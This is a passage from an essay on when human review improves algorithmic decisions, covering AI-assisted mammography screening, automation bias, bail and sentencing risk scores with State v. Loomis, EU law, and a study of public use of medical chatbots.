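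Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, state that a radiologist should act when the odds of disease exceed C divided by B, which is the same rule expressed in odds. The man with asthma applied this rule when he decided to go to hospital if his chance of an emergency was above 1 in 51.

If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold for recall is a 1 in 21 chance of cancer, or about 4.8%. A radiologist can then be right to recall a woman who very probably doesn't have cancer. About 70% of the women recalled in MASAI's AI group did not have it.

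The same score can justify one action and rule out another. Radiologists found cancer in about 28% of the women whose AI scores were in the top 1%, which is ample reason to recall them but not enough to operate. A biopsy would show within days whether a woman has cancer, so in the decision to operate, B is only the loss from a short delay, while C is the loss from needless surgery. If needless surgery is 50 times as bad as the delay, the threshold for operating is 50 in 51, or 98%.

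B also depends on whether the cancer would have caused harm. If half the cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm, the average loss from missing one falls by half, and the threshold for recall rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. Women also differ in how much they dread a biopsy or a missed cancer, so a screening programme that applies one threshold to everybody decides for them how to weigh the two.

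The 4.8% threshold applies to p, the probability of cancer given everything one knows, which can include more than the score. It therefore doesn't require recalling every woman who scored 10, even though radiologists found cancer in 7.2% of them. The radiologists had also looked at the scans, and in the first analysis they recalled only 416 of the 2,875 women with that score. Half of those recalled had cancer.

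Radiologists cleared roughly 3,250 high-scoring women, and a little over 1% of them may have had a cancer that surfaced later. This rough estimate relies on earlier studies of the same AI version, cited by Lång and colleagues, in which about 45% of interval cancers had scored 10. If the same share held in the full trial, about 37 of its 82 interval cancers were in high-scoring women. The estimated rate is well below 4.8%, which suggests that the radiologists were right not to recall everyone with a high score.

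### When a check does more good than harm

Reviewing those scans took radiologists time, and they could have made things worse by clearing women who had cancer. A second rule is to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits of review.

Suppose the AI reaches a verdict and a person reviews it before it takes effect. The AI is wrong in a fraction e of cases. The reviewer catches each error with probability c, which avoids a loss L, so the average gain is e·c·L. In the other cases the AI is right, but the reviewer overturns its verdict with probability h and causes a loss M. Each review also costs k. The net benefit per case is

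e·c·L − (1 − e)·h·M − k.

The numbers in these three illustrations are invented, with the cost of one review as the unit.

| Illustration | e | c | L | h | M | k | Net benefit per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the AI is rarely wrong | 0.001 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 0.3 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.9 |
| B: the AI is often wrong | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 15 − 0.2 − 1 = 13.8 |
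| C: wrong overrides are costly | 0.02 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 1 | 6 − 29.4 − 1 = −24.4 |

Illustrations A and B have the same stakes and the same reviewer. Review is wasteful in A because the AI makes so few errors for the reviewer to catch. Review becomes worthwhile when the AI is wrong in about 1 case in 250.

In C, human review would do harm even if it were free. The reviewer catches 30% of errors and overturns only 3% of correct verdicts, but correct verdicts are 49 times as common as errors. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer therefore fixes 6 mistakes and makes about 29 new ones. Many people would think human review is essential here because the stakes are high whichever way a mistake goes, but doubling both L and M would double the harm from review.

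Review helps in a case like C only if the reviewer is more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one. If the AI were wrong only once in 1,000 cases, the figure would be 999. The more accurate the system, the better a reviewer must be at telling its errors from its correct answers. The same applies to a judge who overrides a risk score.

One remedy in C is to limit what the reviewer can do. If she can order another test but can't overturn the verdict, the harm from a mistaken intervention might fall from 1,000 to 20, and the net benefit becomes 6 − 0.6 − 1 = 4.4. Screening partly works like this already. A radiologist who mistakenly doubts a reassuring score sends a healthy woman for more tests, which is unpleasant but rarely disastrous. Mistakenly dismissing a high score may mean missing a cancer, which is one reason to have two people read those scans.

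### Is it worth reading the low-risk scans?

MASAI provides real figures for part of this rule. Suppose a programme cleared every woman with an AI score of 1 to 7. Then e·c is the share of scans in which the AI would have cleared a woman but the radiologist found cancer. That happened in 6 of 30,464 scans, or about 1 in 5,000.

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour. At that speed, a radiologist reads for about 100 hours per cancer found among scans scoring 1 to 7, and about four hours among those scoring 8 or 9. Scans scoring 10 have two readers, who each read for about 17 minutes per cancer found.

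Radiologists recalled 440 women who had scored between 1 and 9, and 404 of them did not have cancer. These false alarms put h at about 1.1%, close to the value in illustrations A and B. But 114 of the 440 recalls were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump, and a programme could act on those symptoms without anyone reading the scan.

Whether finding one cancer is worth 100 hours of a radiologist's time depends on what else she could do with those hours, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. She might well save more lives by giving scans that score 8 or 9 a second reading, or by seeing recalled patients sooner. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats human judgement as costly information that an organisation should seek where it most affects the final decision. MASAI took a partial step in this direction by dropping the second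 reading for 92% of women and keeping the first.

These figures don't quite settle the matter, because the radiologists knew each scan's score when they read it. They may have looked less carefully at scans the AI had rated safe. If so, more than six cancers could have been found in that group, and the radiologists' catch rate was lower than it could have been.

### What reviewers miss when the machine is wrong

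Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output that one would have rejected unaided. It lowers c in the review rule. An early experiment on mammograms found a great deal of it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to place each scan in one of the standard categories of suspicion, and gave them suggestions said to come from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

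| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who copied every suggestion on those 40 scans would have been right 70% of the time. Based on the averages in the table, very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time and inexperienced ones about 62%. The inexperienced radiologists followed too many wrong suggestions and also departed from about a fifth of the right ones.

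Dratsch and colleagues compared performance on different scans, and some may have been harder than others. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by having the same people read the same scans twice. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then read them again with it six weeks later. On the 14 scans with a cancer that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Eye tracking also showed that their gaze settled on slightly fewer points per second with AI (0.44 against 0.47).

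The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 scans where the AI had marked something harmless, the readers correctly cleared more women with its help (39%) than without it (21%). A reader can examine a mark and reject it, but when the AI misses a cancer, the reader has no mark to check and can easily miss it too. Checking marks takes time, though, which raises k. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds for scans with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

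But false alarms can mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Each experience level had only about three readers, but the pattern agrees with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience at least partly protects people.

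These experiments probably exaggerate how often automation bias does harm, because the researchers included disproportionately many AI errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* (2025), accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, AI feedback helps people as long as it is right more than about 26% of the time. The threshold is 42% for students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, but any AI system worth buying is far more accurate than that.

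In another respect, though, the experiments may overstate how well reviewers would do in practice. In Taib and colleagues' test, two-thirds of the scans showed a cancer, so the readers had good reason to keep looking. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. Cancers are much rarer in scans that MASAI's AI scored between 1 and 7 than they were in that test.

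MASAI's designers knew about this effect and tried to use it. They showed radiologists the risk score in advance to make them less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk scans or miss cancers in high-risk ones. The overall results suggest that this worked, since the radiologists found more cancers without raising more false alarms. It is harder to know whether it delayed diagnosis for a few women in the low-risk group.

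### Experts who trust themselves too much

A reviewer can also rely too little on an AI. Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predicted probabilities and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They compared each answer with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although the clinical history did.

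The radiologists moved towards the AI's answer, but not far enough. They also treated its assessment as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. If the same shadow leads both the AI and a radiologist to raise the chance of disease from 50% to 70%, a radiologist who counts that shadow twice will arrive at 84%.

As a result, AI predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was not. A radiologist who is sure of a correct diagnosis should mostly ignore an uncertain AI prediction, but in the experiment such predictions led people away from correct answers.

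Under-reliance and automation bias can occur in the same person. She may override correct AI verdicts because she is too confident in her own reading, and still overlook a cancer because the AI marked nothing. Under-reliance raises h and automation bias lowers c. Both make review worse, so one doesn't cancel out the other.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for a general pattern in 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in medicine and many other fields. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. (Standard deviations are the usual unit for comparing results across different tasks.) Involving a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better alone, while adding the AI raised it by 0.46 when the person was better alone.

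In one of those experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If they are right, the reviewers who can reliably spot an AI's errors tend to be those who could do the task well without it.

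Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average, which weakens the case that a better display would turn weak reviewers into good ones. Newer systems might do better than those in the experiments, which ended in 2023.

MASAI is consistent with these results. It compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and Vaccaro and colleagues also found gains in that comparison. The trial has no bearing on their other finding, that when an AI outperforms people, the two together often do worse than the AI alone.

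### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

If people are bad at combining an AI's opinion with their own, an organisation can decide beforehand which cases go to the AI and which go to a person. For the radiologists they studied, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement correctly, it would be worth showing them the prediction in many more cases.

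Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this kind of division on a different task, in which members of the public judged whether factual statements were true. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave the uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's prediction for those cases added almost nothing.

The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The three economists estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of labour would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. Fact-checking by the public differs greatly from radiology, because radiologists are highly trained and often know things about the patient that the AI doesn't. But the estimate shows how quickly the case for review can weaken as e falls.

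MASAI divided the task more cautiously than this. The AI selected which mammograms a second radiologist would read, and even that saved 48,000 readings. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which researchers had divided a task in advance, so there is less evidence about this approach than about showing people an AI's answer and letting them choose.

### When the machine changes, or the reviewer does

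The numbers in a hospital's review rule may change from one year to the next. MASAI used one make of X-ray machine, one version of one AI system, and mostly experienced radiologists at a single centre. A new scanner or a different population could make the AI less reliable without anyone noticing.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) describes results from two other countries that suggest AI-supported screening works there. After Denmark introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans and false alarms fell. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,000 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study was a randomised trial, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

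Computer-aided detection, an older technology that also marked suspicious areas on mammograms, is a warning against relying on early results. American clinics adopted it widely. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the assumed benefit.

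A clinic would have trouble spotting a decline in sensitivity by counting the cancers it detects. At the rates in MASAI's AI group, 10,000 women would have about 79 cancers, and screening would find about 64 of them. If sensitivity fell from 80.5% to 70%, screening would find about 55. But chance can easily move the count by 8 in either direction, so a drop of 9 in one year would be weak evidence of a decline. Interval cancers would be better evidence, but they take up to two years to appear.

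The spread of risk scores would give a faster warning. Transpara's designers calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of scans. In MASAI, 7% of scans scored 10, and in the first analysis 76% scored between 1 and 7 instead of the expected 70%. These women may simply have had a lower risk of cancer than those whose scans the designers used. Still, a sudden shift in these shares after a clinic replaced its scanners would be a reason to check the AI within days. Unchanged shares would be less informative, because an AI could give the usual number of high scores to the wrong women.

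Lång and colleagues say that any programme using AI needs a system to monitor it, and they are storing the trial's mammograms to test future versions of the software. Pesapane advises radiologists to record every disagreement with the AI, so that after a year they can see where it fails on their own patients. Both kinds of monitoring need people to read scans. A programme could save a lot of time by leaving low-risk scans to the AI, but radiologists should still read a random sample of them, since otherwise the programme would learn of missed cancers only when they were found later.

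Reviewers' performance can change as well. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after.

The study compared different patients at different times and did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the drop. If AI use was the cause, the doctors may have lost some of their skill, though three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. They may instead have searched less carefully once they were used to the AI pointing things out. Either way, they were finding less on their own, which is what matters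 for review.

Suppose a reviewer's catch rate fell by the same proportion, about a fifth. In the first two illustrations, c would drop from 0.3 to 0.24, and review would become worthwhile when the AI was wrong in 1 case in 200 instead of 1 in 250. That change is small, but it can compound. As reviewers get worse, the rule favours less review, which gives them less practice and makes them worse still. A programme that followed the rule strictly would review too little, because the rule counts only a review's benefit in that one case and omits its value as practice.

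MASAI doesn't show whether radiologists lose skill in this way, because all of them kept practising unaided throughout the trial. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI or without it. They seem to have improved with experience. Reading with AI found 20% more cancers than reading without it in the first analysis and 29% more in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have been learning how to read with AI.

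A programme that adopts AI could keep something like the die and have radiologists read without AI in one in every five or ten sessions. It could also slip old scans with known cancers into the low-risk pile. Cancers would then be less rare in that pile, which should keep radiologists more alert, and the programme could measure how many they still catch.

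## Bail and sentencing risk scores: when officials override, and what the person judged is owed

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the accused person can go home until trial or must first pay cash bail. Many courts give the judge a risk score that estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and some judges also see a score at sentencing. Judges can override these scores, as radiologists can override an AI. But a radiologist and her patient both want to find any cancer, whereas a defendant wants to go home and the court may want to hold him. Even an accurate score may therefore not be enough to justify the decision to him.

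### What a score leaves the judge to decide

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system based on a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. The PSA produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for the risk of violence (Imai, Shin and colleagues, *Triage Score*, 2026). Each jurisdiction then uses its own table to turn these into a recommendation, such as release without bail.

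The scores estimate what will happen if the judge does not intervene. A judge also needs to know how much difference bail would make. Let p₀ be the chance of a new arrest if she releases the person and p₁ the chance if she imposes bail. If c is the harm of imposing bail, measured against a new crime as 1, then bail is worth imposing only when

p₀ − p₁ > c.

Suppose two men each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Bail would cut the first man's chance to 10% but leave the second man's at 30%. A judge who counts bail as a tenth as bad as a new crime should impose it on the first man, because the 0.2 drop in his risk outweighs the 0.1 harm of bail. The judge should release the second man without bail, although the two have identical scores. Imai and colleagues add that bail can also lead someone to commit a crime they would not have committed without it.

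The value of c cannot be determined from data, because it depends on how bad it is to jail someone whom no court has convicted. Judges can agree on every probability and still disagree about how bad that is.

A risk score omits even more of what matters in sentencing. A sentence may be meant to punish, deter or rehabilitate, as well as to keep a dangerous person away from others, and a high risk of reoffending doesn't show that someone deserves a longer punishment.

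### State v. Loomis

The best-known ruling on such scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's commercial risk tool, which rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

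Loomis argued that the scores had violated his right to due process in three ways. Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret, so he couldn't check its accuracy. The scores described a group of similar offenders, but he was entitled to an individual sentence. They also took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could check the inputs, since his report listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as his previous arrests. It also held that considering sex made the predictions more accurate, and that he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. The court expected judges to use their discretion in weighing the group data. It noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases.

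But the court also limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores must state these limits and warn that:

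- Northpointe has kept secret how the tool weighs each factor.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares people with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
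- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

In effect, the court told judges to weigh the score but never defer to it. The warnings give them little help in deciding how much weight it deserves. A judge who reads that some studies have raised questions about how the scores classify minority offenders doesn't know whether to treat a Black defendant's 8 as a 7 or a 5, or to leave it unchanged. A table showing how often people with each score had reoffended in Wisconsin would have been more useful, but none existed.

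The trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, which made the sentence easy to uphold. But if scores never change a sentence, courts have no reason to use them.

Loomis's complaint about group data also applies to judges. A judge who expects a man with 12 arrests to offend again is generalising from other people. The complaint is stronger if it means the score omits something important about the defendant.

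### The broken leg

Psychologists have studied that problem since 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts' predictions and simple statistical rules. The rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such studies and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. The experts did clearly better in only eight, although they often had more information. One advantage of a rule is that, unlike a person, it always gives the same answer for the same facts.

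Meehl also described when an expert should override a rule. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The injury is easy to verify, it almost certainly settles the question, and it is too rare for the formula to include. A bail judge might similarly know that a man who missed several court dates was in another county's jail on each of them.

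People treat too many cases as exceptions to a rule. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed research in which experts could see a rule's prediction and depart from it, and the experts generally did worse than if they had always followed the rule. Almost every defendant is unusual in some way, and it is easy to mistake an unusual fact for a decisive one. Policy Research Associates found that pretrial scores predicted misconduct equally well whether or not people had mental illnesses or addictions. A judge who overrides a score because a defendant is mentally ill is therefore probably making a mistake, though the illness may be a good reason to offer treatment.

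A judge who spots most of the real exceptions to a rule can still make more errors by overriding it than by following it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 defendants have a "broken leg", an unusual fact that makes the rule wrong, and a judge spots 18 of them. She also sees an exception in 100 of the other 980 cases, where the rule is right 75% of the time. Her overrides correct 43 errors (18 plus 25) and create 75, so she makes 32 more errors than if she had followed the rule every time.

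### Mistakes that nobody sees

If a judge jails a man until trial, nobody finds out whether he would have committed a crime if released. The judge's decision determines whose outcomes researchers can observe, which they call the selective-labels problem. Hurricane forecasters don't have this problem and can learn from their mistakes, because a storm takes the same path whatever they predict.

Suppose 100 people have the same score. Judges release 60 of them, of whom 15 are arrested again, and jail the other 40. If all 100 had been released, the rearrest rate could have been anywhere from 15%, if none of those 40 were arrested again, to 55%, if all of them were. The 25% rate among those released is a fair estimate for the whole group only if judges chose whom to jail without any insight into who was dangerous.

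The problem also distorts what judges learn from overriding a score. If a judge releases a man against a recommendation and he commits another crime, she may read about it in the newspaper. But if she jails a man needlessly, she never learns that it was a mistake and may go on believing she was right.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, offers a partial solution. It uses New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which some judges were much more lenient than others with similar defendants. The researchers started with the people lenient judges had released, because their outcomes were known, and had an algorithm choose which of them to jail until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. They then looked at missed court dates, the risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law, and compared the rate among the remaining people with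 the rate among those the stricter judge had released.

In the researchers' simulations, following the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates. The judges had released almost half of the defendants the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%. These figures estimate what might have happened if the city had let the algorithm decide, so they don't measure how judges would have used its advice.

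New York now gives its judges a different tool. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that the tool recommended release without conditions in 88% of 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. A judge overrides that recommendation by imposing conditions or holding the person. If holding someone is a mistake, nobody sees it, because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released.

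Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a US city who had an algorithm's recommendations. Using methods they developed to account for missing outcomes, they found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

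So the broken-leg exception is real, but few judges in that city could recognise it. Barring all judges from overriding a score would discard the good judges' knowledge along with the others' errors. A court would have to identify its good judges by how their past overrides turned out, not by their seniority or confidence, using methods like these to allow for the outcomes it can't observe.

### What happened when judges saw the scores

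The most direct test took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. Researchers randomly selected half of the bail hearings, and the court commissioner, who acts as the judge, saw the PSA's scores and recommendation only in those hearings.

Randomly choosing the cases in which commissioners see the scores gets around part of the selective-labels problem, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Suppose each half of the cases has 1,000 people, and about the same number in each would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Nobody knows that number, but researchers can count the people who were released and stayed out of trouble. If there are 600 when commissioners don't see the scores and 620 when they do, then seeing the scores has spared about 20 people a needless demand for cash. Researchers can measure this difference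 without knowing how many needless demands there were in either half.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's final results. Commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations when they saw the scores. For people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, they granted release without cash bail in 45% of cases when they saw the scores and 58% when they didn't. But among all defendants, 28% were accused of new crimes when commissioners saw the scores and 27% when they didn't, a difference small enough to be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

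Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, the PSA may have been poor at distinguishing risky people from safe ones in Dane County, since people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Second, they estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, so p₀ and p₁ were the same for nearly everyone. Even a perfect risk score would then have prevented little crime, although it could have spared many people from paying or staying in jail for no benefit.

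If the county had always followed the PSA, it would have demanded more needless bail without clearly reducing mistaken releases, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis of 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. When commissioners decided without the scores, they released someone for whom the PSA recommended cash bail in 21% of cases, and demanded cash from someone it recommended releasing in 9%. For missed court dates, the commissioners' own decisions were preferable if a needless bail demand is at least 1.63 times as bad as mistakenly releasing someone who then misses court. Llama 3, an open-weight language model from 2024, was also harsher than the commissioners when given the same facts as the PSA. A newer model might reason better, but it would still lack any facts the PSA doesn't use.

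In Utah, by contrast, judges were often harsher than the PSA. In Imai and colleagues' randomised trial there, when the PSA recommended release without bail, judges who hadn't seen it demanded cash in about 80% of cases, and judges who had seen it did so in about 72%. The same scoring system can seem harsh in one place and lenient in another, partly because each jurisdiction has its own table for turning scores into recommendations. Judges who defer to the PSA are therefore deferring partly to a local policy on how much risk to accept.

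Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, probably because leniency was less risky for judges when they could point to the recommendation if something went wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before a contested re-election and returned to normal soon after. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. A judge who follows a recommendation to avoid blame is not strictly deferring to it, because he hasn't adopted the algorithm's view of the defendant.

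### Serving the court without serving the defendant

If a better score did make a court's decisions more accurate, a judge might have good reason to follow it under Raz's normal justification thesis, because she wants to protect the public and avoid jailing people needlessly. The thesis can still fail to justify the score's authority over the defendant. The score doesn't help him get to court on time or keep his job, and a judge who follows it may leave him worse off even when the prediction is correct.

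One reply is that the defendant is also a citizen, who benefits from courts that prevent crime and jail fewer people. Almost everyone might choose the more accurate court if they didn't know who would be arrested. I accept that as an argument for accurate courts in general, but it doesn't show a particular defendant that the court has used the score properly in his case.

 

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that even when power is used wisely, the right people must hold it and follow proper procedures, and citizens must be able to find out whether they do. Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, because the community authorises their power. Officials needn't explain every decision to everyone, but a reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn what rules and evidence a court used, whether it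 treated like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and who was responsible.

One objection is that most patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that medicine has trials to verify that treatments work, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and goals that doctors and patients share. State power often lacks all three. Bail is a partial exception because Dane County ran a trial, but the trial found no benefit. Even a successful trial wouldn't have given the court and the defendant the same interests.

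In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) separate how well someone uses power from whether they are entitled to it. You might manage a friend's money much better than she does, but that doesn't entitle you to take it over. They reject theories like Raz's that base legitimacy on good results. They also argue that COMPAS gave Northpointe influence over decisions that used to belong to the state. One such decision is how many people to jail needlessly for each crime prevented, on which reasonable citizens disagree.

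A defender of Raz could say that the judge still holds the authority and the score is only her instrument, much as the aviation regulator holds the authority behind a collision warning. This argument fits the PSA in Dane County fairly well, because a public council adopted it and the table of recommendations reflected state law and local policy. It fits COMPAS less well, because neither the judge nor the public can see which choices Northpointe made.

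### Are judges any easier to explain?

Human judges are opaque too. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that elections affect detention decisions, but no judge would write that she detained someone because of an election. The PSA's inputs are public, and the printout that a judge receives shows their values for the defendant. The defendant can check those values more easily than a judge's impression of him.

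Lazar replies that courts can show what procedure a judge followed, what evidence she had and what reasons she gave, without having to reveal her private motives. Wisconsin's appeal courts, for instance, can overturn a sentence if the judge didn't explain the reasoning behind it. That is a real safeguard, but a judge can give respectable reasons that differ from her actual ones, and an appeal court may not be able to tell.

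The comparison with judges therefore shows that scores aren't always harder to explain than human decisions. But keeping the formula secret is still unjustified, because Northpointe could publish its weights, unlike a judge, who can't publish her intuitions. An official must also still answer for the decision.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A separate directive for police and criminal courts prohibits solely automated decisions that seriously harm a person's interests unless a law permits them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention.

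Having a person sign whatever the computer produces may not avoid these limits. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In February 2025 the same court ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. Both cases concerned credit, so they don't settle what a criminal court must disclose. However, Loomis had no comparable way to get Northpointe's formula examined.

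The EU's AI Act adds rules for the systems themselves. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. It classes many other tools for police and judges as high-risk, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. This requirement was to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for these high-risk uses. A points system as simple as the PSA might not count as AI under the Act.

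A court could meet the oversight duty and still make worse decisions than its software if its judges override as badly as most of those Angelova and colleagues studied. Oversight can still protect a defendant if the judge hears him explain what the score leaves out. Imai and colleagues report that judges in Utah made the first bail decision from the paperwork alone, with no hearing and no statement from the defendant or his lawyer. A man who had missed court because he was in another county's jail could not have told the judge this before that decision.

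## Health advice from chatbots: can a machine be an authority, and can the public recognise one?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom can tell it anything, whereas a defendant may have no chance to tell the court what a risk score leaves out. But the chatbot user has to know which facts matter and then judge the answer without medical training. In a large British experiment, people had so much trouble with both tasks that they did no better with chatbots than with the sources they normally use at home.

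### Good chatbots, poor results

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to read short medical scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. Three doctors had revised ten scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions a patient should consider, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain.

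The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted. Everyone chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming any condition on the doctors' list counted as correct.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
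|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using chatbots | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | 1.76 times the odds of chatbot users (about 47%) | No significant difference from chatbot users |

The chatbots did worse in conversations with users partly because users left out information. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of these conversations, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the user never added more symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could suggest.

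The rest of the loss came when people chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The chatbots also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

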